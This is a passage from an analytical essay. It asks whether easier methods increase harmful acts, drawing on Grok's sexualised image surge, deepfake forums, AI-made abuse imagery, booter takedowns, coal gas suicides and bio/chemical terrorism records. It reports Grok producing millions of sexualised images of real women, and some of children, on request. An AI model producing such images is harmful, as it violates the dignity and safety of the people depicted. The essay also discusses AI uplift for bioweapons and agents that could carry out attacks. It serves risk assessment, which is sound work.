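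The Michigan survey supports the same conclusion. Gun owners were no more likely than other people to have thought about shooting someone. About three in ten American adults own a gun, so roughly six million people probably own one and have had the thought. Yet only 1.5 million adults, whether they own a gun or not, say they have ever taken one somewhere to shoot someone. So at least three-quarters of the gun owners who had the thought did not get even that far.

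Access to means still matters to some people. About a fifth of those who had thought about shooting someone had also thought about getting a gun to do it, so they may have seen not having one as an obstacle. Hicks argues that waiting periods and background checks could stop people who act on impulse. But lack of a gun does not seem to be what stopped the other four-fifths.

The argument from cars and knives has two weaknesses. The first is that cars and knives are easy to get but not easy to use on people, because the attacker has to be there, face the victims and expect prison or death. The customers of the fake hitman websites seem to have paid largely to avoid this. A tool that only gave instructions would leave most of these obstacles in place, but one that let someone kill from far away without being identified would remove several of them. The rarity of attacks with cars and knives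 is weak evidence of how people would respond to a tool like that.

The second weakness is that the argument depends on would-be attackers settling for a simple attack, and some may not. Schneier suggested that al-Qaeda had held out for something as spectacular as 11 September, and a person who wants to kill thousands may see no point in stabbing three people. He would do nothing while the attack he wanted was out of reach, so he would look just like someone with no wish to kill. Car and knife attacks rose after Islamic State called for them, which suggests that many attackers accept simpler methods, but we can't tell from this how many others are still waiting.

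A few people would be enough to make a difference. If 99.9 per cent of Jenkins's 60,000 sympathisers would never attack, however easy it became, and the rest are waiting for a method they can use, that leaves 60 people, more than twice as many as attacked in those 16 years.

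## When a way of doing harm gets easier or harder, how much does the harm change?

If difficulty keeps some people from doing harm, attempts should rise when a method gets easier and fall when it gets harder. Researchers have counted incidents before and after several such changes, mostly for acts much less serious than murder. These counts are the most direct evidence on the elasticity of attempts, but they are hard to interpret. Other things usually change at the same time as the difficulty of an act, and some people who seem to have started or stopped have only switched methods.

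### Sexualised images made with Grok

Making and spreading a fake nude of a real person used to take four steps, according to Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou's *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026). The user had to find a "nudify" app or a suitable AI model, upload photos of the target, generate the image in private and post it elsewhere. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, reduced this to one step. A user could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to change her clothes, and Grok would post the result in the same thread.

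Grok's editing feature came out in December 2025. On 31 December Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok and owns X, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surged. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 Grok images in the nine days before his posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of the later images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

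The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reached a higher figure. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group classed 12,995 of 20,000 randomly chosen images as sexualised, which scales up to about three million over 11 days. The group counted men and children too, and it treated images of anyone in swimwear or underwear as sexualised. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is scaled up from 101 in the sample.

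There is no published figure for the sexualised share before 31 December, but the minimum increase can be calculated from the counts. Even if all 311,762 earlier images were sexualised images of women, 1.8 million is nearly six times as many. If only a tenth were, the increase was nearly sixtyfold.

The new feature probably doesn't explain all of this. Requests rose sharply on the day Musk showed millions of people what Grok could do, and his picture suggested that it was a joke. Some users had presumably made such images with nudify apps before, but those apps work in private, so outsiders can't count their output. Switching from public forums can explain very little, because MrDeepfakes, one of the largest, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

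X then made the images harder to get by limiting Grok's image-making to paying users on 8 January, which cut the volume sharply. About a week later, it said it would block images of real people in revealing clothing. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the separate Grok app still undressed people after that, so some of the demand may have moved rather than disappeared.

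Fontana and colleagues sampled public Grok conversations from 19 February to 27 March 2026. In about 3 per cent of the 50,041 image conversations they could analyse, the user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok produced one. This figure is not directly comparable with the 41 per cent in January, because their definition was stricter and they counted conversations instead of images.

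Their study does have a denominator, which is rare in this field. The requests came from 839 people, or 4.2 per cent of everyone in the sample who had asked Grok for an image. That is 42,000 per million in about five weeks, with the restrictions in place. The fake hitman website received 0.08 serious orders per million adults a year. People who ask Grok for images are not a representative sample of adults, but the gap between the two rates is too wide for any reasonable choice of denominator to close. Fontana and colleagues also found that nine users accounted for a fifth of the cases, so the number of people behind the millions of images in January was probably far smaller than the number of images.

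### What happened when a deepfake forum closed

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people, real or AI-made, without their consent. A week later the website MrDeepfakes shut down after losing a service provider. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined what happened on three other websites.

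Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compared each site's deepfake section with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of the site's other pornography sections that had followed a similar path before the change. One site's deepfake section gained 737 more posts a week than its control, and another's gained 103 more. A request board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, gained 3,294. If the law and the closure had put people off, the deepfake sections should have fallen behind their controls. Of the 1,000 opening posts the researchers read on the 4chan board, 86 per cent were requests for sexual fakes, often of a girlfriend, classmate or co-worker.

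Some of this increase came from users who moved from MrDeepfakes, but probably not all of it. That site received 48,734 posts in seven years, or about 130 a week, so its former users would have had to post far more often to produce the whole increase.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro go too far when they write that the law and the shutdown "caused" the rise on 4chan. On the site that gained 737 posts, the deepfake section began to pull ahead of the control sections in March, before either event. AI tools also kept improving during 2025, which made fakes easier to produce but not most of the pornography in the control sections. The deepfake sections might have pulled ahead anyway. The study does show fairly well that closing a leading site did not reduce activity on its rivals.

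Many of these people may also have thought the law did not apply to them. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that forum users knew it covered platforms and people who share the images, but not people who request them or teach others to make them.

### AI-made child abuse imagery

As tools that produce realistic video spread quickly in 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child abuse imagery, found far more AI-made abuse videos. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026) reports 3,440 that year, a rise of 26,362 per cent, which implies a total of 13 the year before.

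The increase looks much smaller once still images are included. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 AI-made images and videos in 2025, up 14 per cent. If IWF counted the same way in both releases, AI-made still images fell from about 7,000 to 4,600 while videos rose. Some offenders may have switched from images to video, or its analysts may have spent more time on video. The harm could still have grown by much more than 14 per cent, because one video can contain far more abuse than one picture.

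AI-made videos were about 5 per cent of the 63,682 criminal videos in the IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*. They do not seem to have replaced other abuse material, since IWF analysts found more of it in 2025 than in any earlier year. An October 2026 notice on the IWF's website reports more AI-made imagery in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, so the pace has at least doubled.

The American figures are larger and harder to interpret. NCMEC, the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, takes reports of abuse material from the public and from technology companies. Reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. But 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's AI services and contained nothing that investigators could act on, so most of that year's increase reflects how one company reports rather than growth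 in demand. More than 12,000 others concerned material that companies had found in the data used to train AI models, which is not evidence of new offending. About 7,000 reports clearly involved users who had made or possessed AI abuse imagery, and another 30,000 involved users who had tried to make it.

### Vehicle attacks spread although cars were no cheaper

Driving into a crowd was a rare form of attack until the mid-2010s. Such attacks then became more common, killing more than 60 people in 2017 and again in 2018, according to Mineta Transportation Institute's *Vehicle Ramming Attacks Fall in 2019* (2019). The idea of using a car this way had spread, though cars had not become cheaper or easier to drive.

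Islamic State urged its followers to attack with vehicles, but many of the people who did so had no connection to the group. Miller and Hayward (2019), in *‘I did my bit’*, treat the attacks as a wave of imitation. According to the University of Kent's summary of their work, media coverage and online networks did as much to spread the method as terrorist propaganda or tighter security at prominent targets. A later count by the Mineta Transportation Institute found that the attacks also come in clusters, which is what imitation would produce.

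Vehicle attacks then declined before increasing again. They killed 19 people in the first nine months of 2019, and Brian Jenkins and Bruce Butterworth, who compiled the figures, could not tell whether barriers and policing had worked or a fad had passed. CIR Magazine's *Vehicle rammings on the rise* reports 27 attacks and 76 deaths worldwide between November 2024 and July 2025. Deaths are a poor guide to the number of attackers. Jenkins and Butterworth (2025) note in *Is It Time to Think Seriously About Vehicle Ramming Attacks?* that a single attack in China caused about half of the deaths in the first six months of that period.

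Twenty-seven attacks in nine months is about 36 a year. Well over a billion people can drive, so the attempt rate is below 0.04 per million drivers a year.

The number of attacks still rose severalfold even though they became no easier to carry out, so the elasticity formula cannot describe this case. People act on what they believe is possible, and many would-be attackers had probably never thought of a car as a weapon. Seeing others become notorious may also have made the attack more attractive. Total violence probably rose less than vehicle attacks did, because some of these drivers would otherwise have used a knife, a gun or a bomb, though we can't tell from the counts how many.

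### Police action against attacks for hire

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks to people with no technical skill, for as little as a few dollars a month. Many customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game, and many wrongly believe buying an attack is legal. They take few precautions. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, logged 2.7 million visits to booter sites that police had seized, and only about 2 per cent of the visitors disguised their location.

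The FBI seized 49 web addresses on 14 December 2022, which took about half of all active booters offline. Many came back under new addresses, typically within a day or two. The seized sites had received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, but their replacements settled at about 5,000.

Attacks fell much less than visits. One network of decoy computers, which researchers use to detect attacks, recorded a drop from about 45,000 a week to 25,000, and another recorded a drop from 80,000 to 40,000. Across their datasets, Vu and colleagues estimate that attacks fell by 20 to 40 per cent, for at most about six weeks. Even this may overstate the takedown's effect, because two of the four datasets also show a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had no clear effect.

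Earlier operations had similar results. Collier, Thomas and colleagues estimated in *Booting the Booters* that an FBI takedown in December 2018 reduced attacks by 32 per cent for ten weeks. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) studied the same takedown in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, using data from internet providers, and also found only a temporary reduction. Closing the booter section of a popular hacking forum in 2016 reduced attacks by 30 per cent for 13 weeks.

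The cheapest measure may have worked best. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that warned people searching for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about as long as the adverts ran, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. The adverts raised only the risk that customers saw, without changing the services or their prices, and that seems to have been enough to deter teenagers who had thought they were doing nothing illegal.

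Small inconveniences mattered too. Collier and colleagues cite a study of one large booter that lost access to PayPal. Only 11 per cent of its PayPal customers switched to paying in bitcoin, though some of the other 89 per cent probably moved to another booter rather than giving up altogether.

Displacement is the main reason the falls didn't last. One surviving booter took about 60 per cent of the market after the 2018 takedown, and new small services filled the gap after the 2022 takedown. In April 2026, police in 21 countries sent warnings to more than 75,000 identified users, according to CERT-EU, the European Union's cybersecurity service. But that month the U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* said the services "have continued to proliferate", after more than 100 seizures in four years.

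### A rough elasticity for booter attacks

The 2022 takedown has good counts before and after, so it can provide a rough elasticity. The formula compares the proportional change in attacks with the proportional change in cost:

Elasticity = −ln(attacks after ÷ attacks before) ÷ ln(cost after ÷ cost before)

Attacks fell by between 20 and 40 per cent. Nobody measured how much harder they became, so we have to assume a figure. A customer whose booter disappeared had to find another one, register, pay again and worry a little more about the police. If this doubled the overall difficulty of an attack for the average customer, the elasticity would be between 0.22 ÷ 0.69 = 0.32 and 0.51 ÷ 0.69 = 0.74.

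| Assumed rise in cost | Elasticity if attacks fell 20% | Elasticity if attacks fell 40% |
|---|---|---|
| By half | 0.55 | 1.26 |
| Doubled | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Quadrupled | 0.16 | 0.37 |

The result depends at least as much on the guess about cost as on the measured fall in attacks. It also assumes that the takedown caused the whole fall, with no contribution from Christmas, and that attacks fell because customers gave up. Some customers may have wanted attacks as much as before but been unable to find a working service for a few weeks, in which case the fall measures a shortage of supply.

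To predict the effect of cheaper attacks from this figure, we must also assume that people respond as strongly to a fall in cost as to a rise. If they do, an elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7 means that cutting the cost to a tenth would multiply attacks by two to five. This estimate is for a petty crime popular with teenagers, so it should not go into a model of terrorism.

### Coal gas and suicide in Britain

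The best-known study of a method becoming unavailable concerns suicide. Until the 1960s, the gas supply in British homes contained poisonous carbon monoxide, which gas companies gradually removed for reasons unrelated to suicide. Clark and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, found that suicides in England and Wales fell 35 per cent, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they were rising in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40 per cent of the deaths in 1963 and almost none by 1975. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, had already shown that gas suicides fell as the carbon monoxide content fell, in every age group and in both sexes.

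These totals also show roughly how many people switched methods. In 1963 about 2,290 people died by gas and 3,430 by other means. In 1975 nearly all of the 3,693 deaths were by other means, about 260 more than other means had caused in 1963. If all of those 260 were people who would once have used gas, other methods replaced about one in nine gas suicides.

Other estimates of displacement are higher. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a systematic review, cites a study in which suicides by other methods in England and Wales rose by 28 per cent. A rise of that size from the 1963 figures would replace about four in ten gas suicides. In Scotland, gas suicides almost disappeared, but the overall suicide rate fell by only 10 per cent between 1962 and 1975, so the rise in other methods offset about three-quarters of the gain. Some of that rise may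 have had other causes. Clark and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, examined whether a general increase in suicide had hidden the benefit in Scotland and the Netherlands. Displacement may have been large in Scotland, but it was far from complete in England and Wales.

Clark and Mayhew concluded that blocking opportunities can prevent even deeply motivated acts, including crimes. Applying their result to attempts at violence has two problems. The first is that it counts deaths rather than attempts. Some people may have switched to less lethal methods and survived, in which case the chance of death fell but the number of attempts did not. This seems to have happened in Western Samoa, where suicides rose and fell with the availability of a highly toxic pesticide but suicide attempts did not, according to *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality*.

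The other problem is that suicide differs from harm to others. A suicidal crisis often passes, so a delay can save a life, whereas a feud or an ideology may last for years. Fear of prison probably deters many would-be killers, but it doesn't hold back a suicidal person. The study is good evidence that people with a strong motive don't always look for another method, but we can't infer from it what share of would-be murderers would do the same.

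### Does it matter how the act feels?

The cases differ both in how difficult the act is and in how it feels to the person doing it. One hypothesis is that people respond most to an easier method when the act feels minor, anonymous and distant, and least when it means killing someone at close quarters.

| Harm | What changed | Change in the count | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images on X | One step instead of four, and heavy publicity | At least 6 times as many within days | Little from public forums, unknown from private apps |
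| AI-made abuse videos | Realistic video tools spread | From 13 to 3,440 in a year | Probably some from AI-made still images |
| Vehicle attacks | The idea spread | From rare to about 36 a year | Unknown |
| Denial-of-service attacks | Police seized half of the services | Down 20–40% for about six weeks | Much of it to other services |
| Suicide in England and Wales | The gas supply stopped being poisonous | Down 35% in 12 years | Between a ninth and four-tenths of gas suicides |

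Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, while a billion drivers commit a few dozen vehicle attacks a year. These figures compare how common the two acts are, whereas elasticity is how much an act increases when it becomes easier. Far more people want to see a sexual picture than want to kill a stranger, however easy or hard either is. Vehicle attacks also rose steeply in proportion, from a tiny base, although they had become no easier. If ten people a year now attempt some kind of massacre and an easier method raised that to 60, the proportional increase would match the minimum for Grok, even though 60 people would be too few for a survey to detect.

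AI-made abuse imagery does not fit part of the hypothesis well. It is extremely serious in law and in most people's view, yet it has grown very quickly. Offenders can make it alone at home, and some tell themselves that an artificial image hurts nobody. The men who approached the decoy "Sweetie" could also act from home. Privacy and distance from the victim therefore seem to matter more than how serious other people consider the act. The coal gas study also suggests this, since Clark and Mayhew thought that people choose a method that is "neither too difficult nor repugnant".

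The other half of the hypothesis has hardly been tested, because killing at close quarters did not become physically easier in any of these cases. Attacks with cars are rare, which suggests that making such killing easier would have a small effect, but this is only an inference.

### Could AI make grave acts feel minor?

Even if the hypothesis is right, it is only limited reassurance, because a new tool can also change how an act feels. Grok changed how it felt to make sexual fakes. Before, someone had to find a nudify site, upload photos of a colleague and post the result, which gave him several chances to notice what he was doing. With Grok, he had almost no such chance, because he only had to type a short reply under a photo, in a week when thousands of others were doing the same.

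AI could do something similar for graver harms if it carried out the act itself. If an agent could break into a hospital's computers on request, its user would have little to do but type and would never see a patient. Gangs that order shootings through teenagers in other countries already have this distance from the violence. But an attacker who uses a chatbot only to plan a stabbing still has to face the victim. The risk that people will feel differently about doing harm is therefore greatest for cyberattacks and other harms they can cause entirely through a computer.

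There are limits to how much harm increases when it gets easier. Most people would refuse to order a death, however few keys they had to press, simply because they would know that someone would die. A company that controls the tool can also make the harm difficult again within days, as X did in January, although nobody can do that for a model people have already downloaded.

The fake hitman website is the closest thing to a test. It appeared to make murder distant and anonymous, yet it drew only about 50 serious orders a year. But it was expensive, and few people knew of it or believed in it. If a working tool removed those obstacles and demand grew sixfold, the minimum increase for Grok, there would be 300 serious orders a year, and the tool, unlike the website, would carry them out.

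## Would people who want mass casualties use biological or chemical weapons if these became easier?

Biological and chemical weapons that could kill thousands have never been easy to make, so researchers can't compare their use before and after access changed, as they did with booters and coal gas. The evidence has to come from the few people who tried anyway and from the weapons other attackers chose.

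Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in July 2026 that almost all the AI company leaders its writers had asked privately named a fast-spreading, deadly pathogen as the AI risk that worried them most. That is a judgement about what AI could help someone do, and it includes no estimate of how many people would want the help.

### Skill and motive rarely meet

Killing thousands of people takes both a motive and an ability. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that the two may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality and a promising career to lose, while someone who wants to kill a crowd of strangers is more often a disturbed loner who could never finish such a project. There are exceptions, such as Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded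 the FBI for nearly 20 years. Amodei fears that AI will give a virologist's ability to loners who lack the virologist's reasons to hold back.

Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to contradict the idea that people who want to cause mass casualties usually lack the skill to do it. Amodei answers that only skilled people can carry out difficult attacks. Suppose one adult in ten has the skill an attack needs, but only one in a hundred of those who want to carry it out. Every successful attacker would still be skilled, so researchers studying attackers would find an educated group. If the attack no longer needed that skill, the other ninety-nine in a hundred could act too. This explains why attackers are educated only when their attacks need education. In Righetti's model, skilled people are instead more likely to attempt an attack with a virus, with a higher attempt rate among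 biology PhDs than among other science graduates. That is also plausible, since people tend to use tools they know.

### A tiny share of a large population

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer badly for it. He thought that if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials, hundreds of people would each destroy a city, out of hatred, revenge or delusion, as part of an extortion plot, or just to see what would happen. He considered it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide.

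The argument doesn't need a figure that high. Suppose everyone who is able to carry out an attack has a one in 100 million chance of trying in a given year. If N people are able, the chance of at least one attempt in t years is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.00000001)^(N × t)

With 100,000 capable people, the chance of at least one attempt over ten years is 1 per cent. With ten million it is 63 per cent, and with a billion an attempt is practically certain, even though nobody in this example has become more violent. The calculation assumes that newly capable people are as likely to try as those who were capable before, and it counts attempts, most of which might fail.

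Bostrom thought that halving the residual might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number could be anything from one to 8,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. If the residual falls from 8,000 people to 4,000, the outcome changes only if devastation would have taken between 4,000 and 8,000 attackers. The probability of that is log 2 ÷ log 8,000, or about 8 per cent.

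That reasoning applies to a weapon easy enough for everyone in the residual to use. While attacks are rare and difficult, halving the number of willing people roughly halves the number of attacks. This makes the case stronger for shrinking the residual through deradicalisation, as the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed in reply to Bostrom. Bostrom thought that screening laboratory staff could help in the first years, when only specialists could use a new weapon.

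The weakest part of the argument is the figure of one in a million, which Bostrom doesn't support with a count. Someone who would build a bomb in an afternoon might not spend a year on it. Bostrom accepts that difficulty matters. He thinks most cities would probably survive if a nuclear bomb took five people a year to build. But if the same effort could produce a pathogen capable of killing billions, a single team could cause those deaths.

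### What the restraint of biologists shows

The main evidence on the other side is that trained biologists rarely attack anyone, although the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 of them a year. Over 25 years, these graduates accumulate about three million person-years. If none of them attempted an attack in that time, the true rate is probably below one per million people a year, which could still be alarming in a much larger group.

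This is good evidence that few trained biologists want to carry out an attack, but it is little evidence about the angry, untrained men Amodei worries about. These men have no laboratory colleagues who might notice something wrong, but they may have less patience, so they could attempt attacks at a higher or lower rate than biologists.

Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than novices, because a disgruntled virologist with AI help is more likely to succeed. But the total risk also depends on how many attackers there are, so novices could still account for more of it if they are a thousand times more numerous.

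### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had the motive and the money, but its biological weapons program failed. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) interviewed imprisoned members, some on death row, for *Aum Shinrikyo*. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on their work to explain why the program failed.

The cult grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Asahara predicted an apocalypse, came to believe that only his followers would survive it, and then decided to bring it about. The turning point seems to have been the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. Seiichi Endo, whom Amodei mistakenly calls the cult's leader, ran the biological programme and had studied virology at doctoral level. Another senior member was a doctor.

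Between 1990 and 1993 the cult released what it believed were two biological weapons, and apparently harmed nobody. It probably never obtained a dangerous strain of either bacterium. One member reportedly fell into a tank of what the cult thought was an extremely potent poison and did not appear to get ill. Its chemists did manage to make the nerve agent sarin, which the cult released on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, explained the difference by saying that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel".

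Aum Shinrikyo is the best evidence that a lack of capability is part of what prevents mass-casualty biological attacks. Its leaders wanted to carry out such an attack, funded the work and kept trying after repeated failures. Bleek thinks their bungling contributed about as much to those failures as the difficulty of the task, and an AI tutor might have helped them avoid some of their mistakes.

But the cult did not act as if it cared only about the number of deaths, since members also went looking for earthquake machines and plasma guns. About a dozen people in the inner circle, or roughly one member in 800, carried out the attacks. Many who worked in the production buildings probably didn't know what they were helping to make. Asahara concluded that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

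The cult's wish to kill also developed gradually. Its leaders first covered up an accidental death, then killed a follower who wanted to leave, and then killed a lawyer, his wife and their baby son. A count of would-be mass murderers in 1987 would probably have missed all of these leaders, so the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group that someone could identify in advance.

### The anthrax letters

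In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010 after concluding that Bruce Ivins, an army anthrax researcher, acted alone. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters* reports the government's view that he was one of the very few researchers in the country who could have made the material.

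Ivins had also spent his 20-year career on an anthrax vaccine programme and feared that the government was about to phase it out. The programme revived after the attacks. Amodei thinks a career holds skilled people back from such attacks, but on the government's account, Ivins's career was his motive. He doesn't fit the apocalyptic residual either, since he apparently wanted to cause alarm rather than end civilisation.

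No court tested the FBI's case against Ivins, because he died in 2008 before prosecutors had charged him. His lawyer said there was no evidence against him, and Rush Holt, the congressman for the area where the letters were posted, doubted that the case would have stood up in court. If the FBI was right, the deadliest biological attack in modern American history came from an insider who didn't need anyone to teach him how to carry it out.

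### Who has tried, and how far they got

START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, collects public reports of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots by groups and individuals outside government. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes 593 cases from 1990 to 2024. Nearly half (284) reached the point of an attack or attempted attack.

| Motive | Cases | Attacks or attempted attacks |
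|---|---|---|
| Islamist | 199 | 70 |
| Ethnic or nationalist | 126 | 56 |
| Cult | 44 | 27 |
| Probably criminal | 43 | 12 |
| Left-wing | 41 | 28 |
| Right-wing | 22 | 2 |
| Anti-abortion | 22 | 22 |
| Other | 36 | 22 |
| Unknown | 60 | 45 |

Formal groups were responsible for 64 per cent of the cases, individuals for 14 per cent and small independent cells for 8 per cent. At least 43 per cent of the attacks took place during insurgencies, so much of this record resembles warfare more than a lone attacker targeting a crowd.

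More than four-fifths of the attacks involved chemicals, and only 28 involved biological agents. Since 2011, every biological attack has used a toxin, a poison that does not spread from person to person. NDU Press (2018) reported that many of the 517 cases in an earlier version of the database were probably attempts at mass destruction, but very few came close to achieving it. Binder counts 546 known deaths in 35 years, and only 65 attacks known to have killed anyone.

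The United States had 125 of the cases, about 3.6 a year, or roughly 0.016 per million adults. Counting secret plots would raise that rate, perhaps by a lot, since specialists think many ricin cases are missing from the public record. Including purely criminal cases would also raise it. START keeps those in a separate database, which has 71 entries, mostly from 2014 to 2023. Individuals acting alone were responsible for 87 per cent of them, and some poisoned members of the public to hurt an employer or a business rival.

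Binder concludes that the people in these databases generally lacked significant chemical or biological skill. START has education data for only 148 of the 541 individuals it has identified, and 105 of those had at least some university education. The share in the whole group is probably lower, because newspapers are more likely to mention that someone has a degree than that they lack one.

In records that go back to 1932, START found only twelve people who, acting alone, killed at least five victims each with poison. They killed 203 people in total, an average of about 17 each, and only one of the twelve is known to have had an advanced education. An unskilled person can therefore kill about as many people with poison as with a gun. At this scale, the harm seems to be limited mostly by how few people intend it, although someone who hopes to kill thousands may not be interested in killing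 17.

The trend is also somewhat reassuring. Ideological cases have generally declined since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. Over the same period, technical information became far easier to find, and Amodei says advances in molecular biology significantly lowered the barrier to making biological weapons. If difficulty were the main obstacle, attempts should have risen. Better policing and the defeat of Islamic State explain part of the decline, and the barrier may have fallen for experts while remaining too high for novices. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that many people want to use these weapons and are just short of being able to.

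### Lone actors and people who want everyone dead

Loners like the one in Amodei's argument are uncommon in these records. Of the 184 identified individuals who acted alone, 136 had criminal rather than ideological motives. Only 11 of the 168 Islamists acted alone. The Jamestown Foundation's *Emerging Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Threats From Europe's Garage Extremists* describes the far right as the exception, with attackers who mostly act alone. START lists 31 of its 56 right-wing individuals as members of formal groups, but members can still plan attacks without their group.

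Ackerman and Pinson (2014) found in *An Army of One* that lone actors and small cells tend to have narrower, more personal motives than larger organisations and largely fit their ambitions to their abilities. Pinson said at a START event that they "hardly demonstrate the behavior of the super-empowered individual of our nightmares". These findings are less reassuring about a future in which biological and chemical weapons are easier to use. If people plan small attacks because that is all they can manage, some of them will plan larger ones when they can manage more.

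Few researchers have studied people who say they want to end humanity, and Bostrom's list of motives comes from reasoning rather than observation. Aum is the nearest case among organised groups, but its members expected to survive. Eric Harris, one of the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999, wrote in his journal that nobody should survive. He and his accomplice planned for about a year and planted bombs that could have killed hundreds. When the bombs failed, they relied on guns. In May 2025, Guy Bartkus, who believed that life was a harm and wanted to rid the planet of it, bombed a fertility clinic in California and killed only himself.

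Statistics record these cases as a school shooting and a bombing, so databases of unconventional weapons must understate the number of people with such wishes. Harris's case also shows that some of these people have the patience for a long project. But two cases are too few to establish a rate, and neither man is known to have made a serious attempt at a biological weapon.

### Why most attackers choose guns and bombs

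Attackers overwhelmingly use conventional weapons. Ouvry, a company that sells protective equipment, counted 201,183 terrorist incidents over 49 years. Nearly half involved explosives and 32 per cent involved firearms. Only 344, or 0.17 per cent, involved chemical weapons, and 36 involved biological weapons.

One reason is that guns nearly always work, while Aum's biological weapons never did. START knows of 32 unconventional plots that the plotters themselves abandoned, and in at least 12 of these they then planned a conventional attack. A British couple, for example, began with ricin in 2016 and then turned to a bomb. An Islamic State cell in Sydney in 2017 gave up a chemical plot, tried to put a bomb on an aircraft, and returned to chemicals when that failed. Binder suspects that other people who carried out conventional attacks had first looked into unconventional ones. Such people would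 be the most likely to switch if unconventional attacks became easier.

AI could remove part of this obstacle by correcting a beginner's mistakes, though the early evidence conflicts. Transformer describes a trial in which the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices laboratory tasks. Those with a mid-2025 AI model did not do significantly better than those with only the internet. Amodei says Anthropic's measurements from about the same time suggested that models might double or triple the likelihood of success in some relevant areas. Models have improved a lot since then, so both results probably understate what AI can do now.

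The need for patience is another obstacle. Amodei accepts that a project lasting months may be too much for most disturbed people, even with an AI to guide them. An AI agent that planned the work and dealt with suppliers would leave them less to do themselves and fewer occasions to give up. Ideological terrorists need this help less. The hijackers of 11 September, for example, spent a long time preparing.

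Other reasons for restraint would remain however good the AI became. Attackers still couldn't aim a contagious disease or keep it away from their own side. Chemical weapons stay roughly where they are released, so attackers who want to choose their victims are more likely to switch to chemicals than to germs. Amodei warns that future biology might allow attacks on people of a particular ancestry, which would remove the targeting problem for some of the most hateful groups.

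Many attackers also want to be seen. A gunman can act out a military fantasy and become famous the same day, while an epidemic may take weeks to appear and could pass for a natural outbreak, and AI does little to change that. However, Ackerman and Pinson found that unconventional attacks by lone actors and small cells tend to get better media coverage than those by formal terrorist organisations, so someone who wants attention might choose one.

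The last reason is habit, which could change suddenly. Amodei observes that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s, although no new technology caused the change. Murderers seem to copy one another, as they did when vehicle attacks spread. The 2001 anthrax letters set off a wave of hoaxes with harmless powder. Hardly anyone who wanted to copy the real attack could have done it then, but some imitators could if they had a capable AI without working safeguards.

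Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk when the chances are added up over several years and millions of people. If imitation matters as much as he thinks, attempts could stay near zero for years and rise sharply after the first success. A few years without attempts after AI became good enough to help would then be only weak evidence that nobody wanted to try.

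## What do chatbot records and AI-assisted attacks show so far?

Some people considering an attack now ask a chatbot for help, and the company that runs it can keep a record of the conversation. More than a billion people use AI systems. ChatGPT alone handles more than 2.5 billion queries a day, according to Mother Jones. AI companies can therefore observe early interest in violence across a far larger population than any police force or survey reaches.

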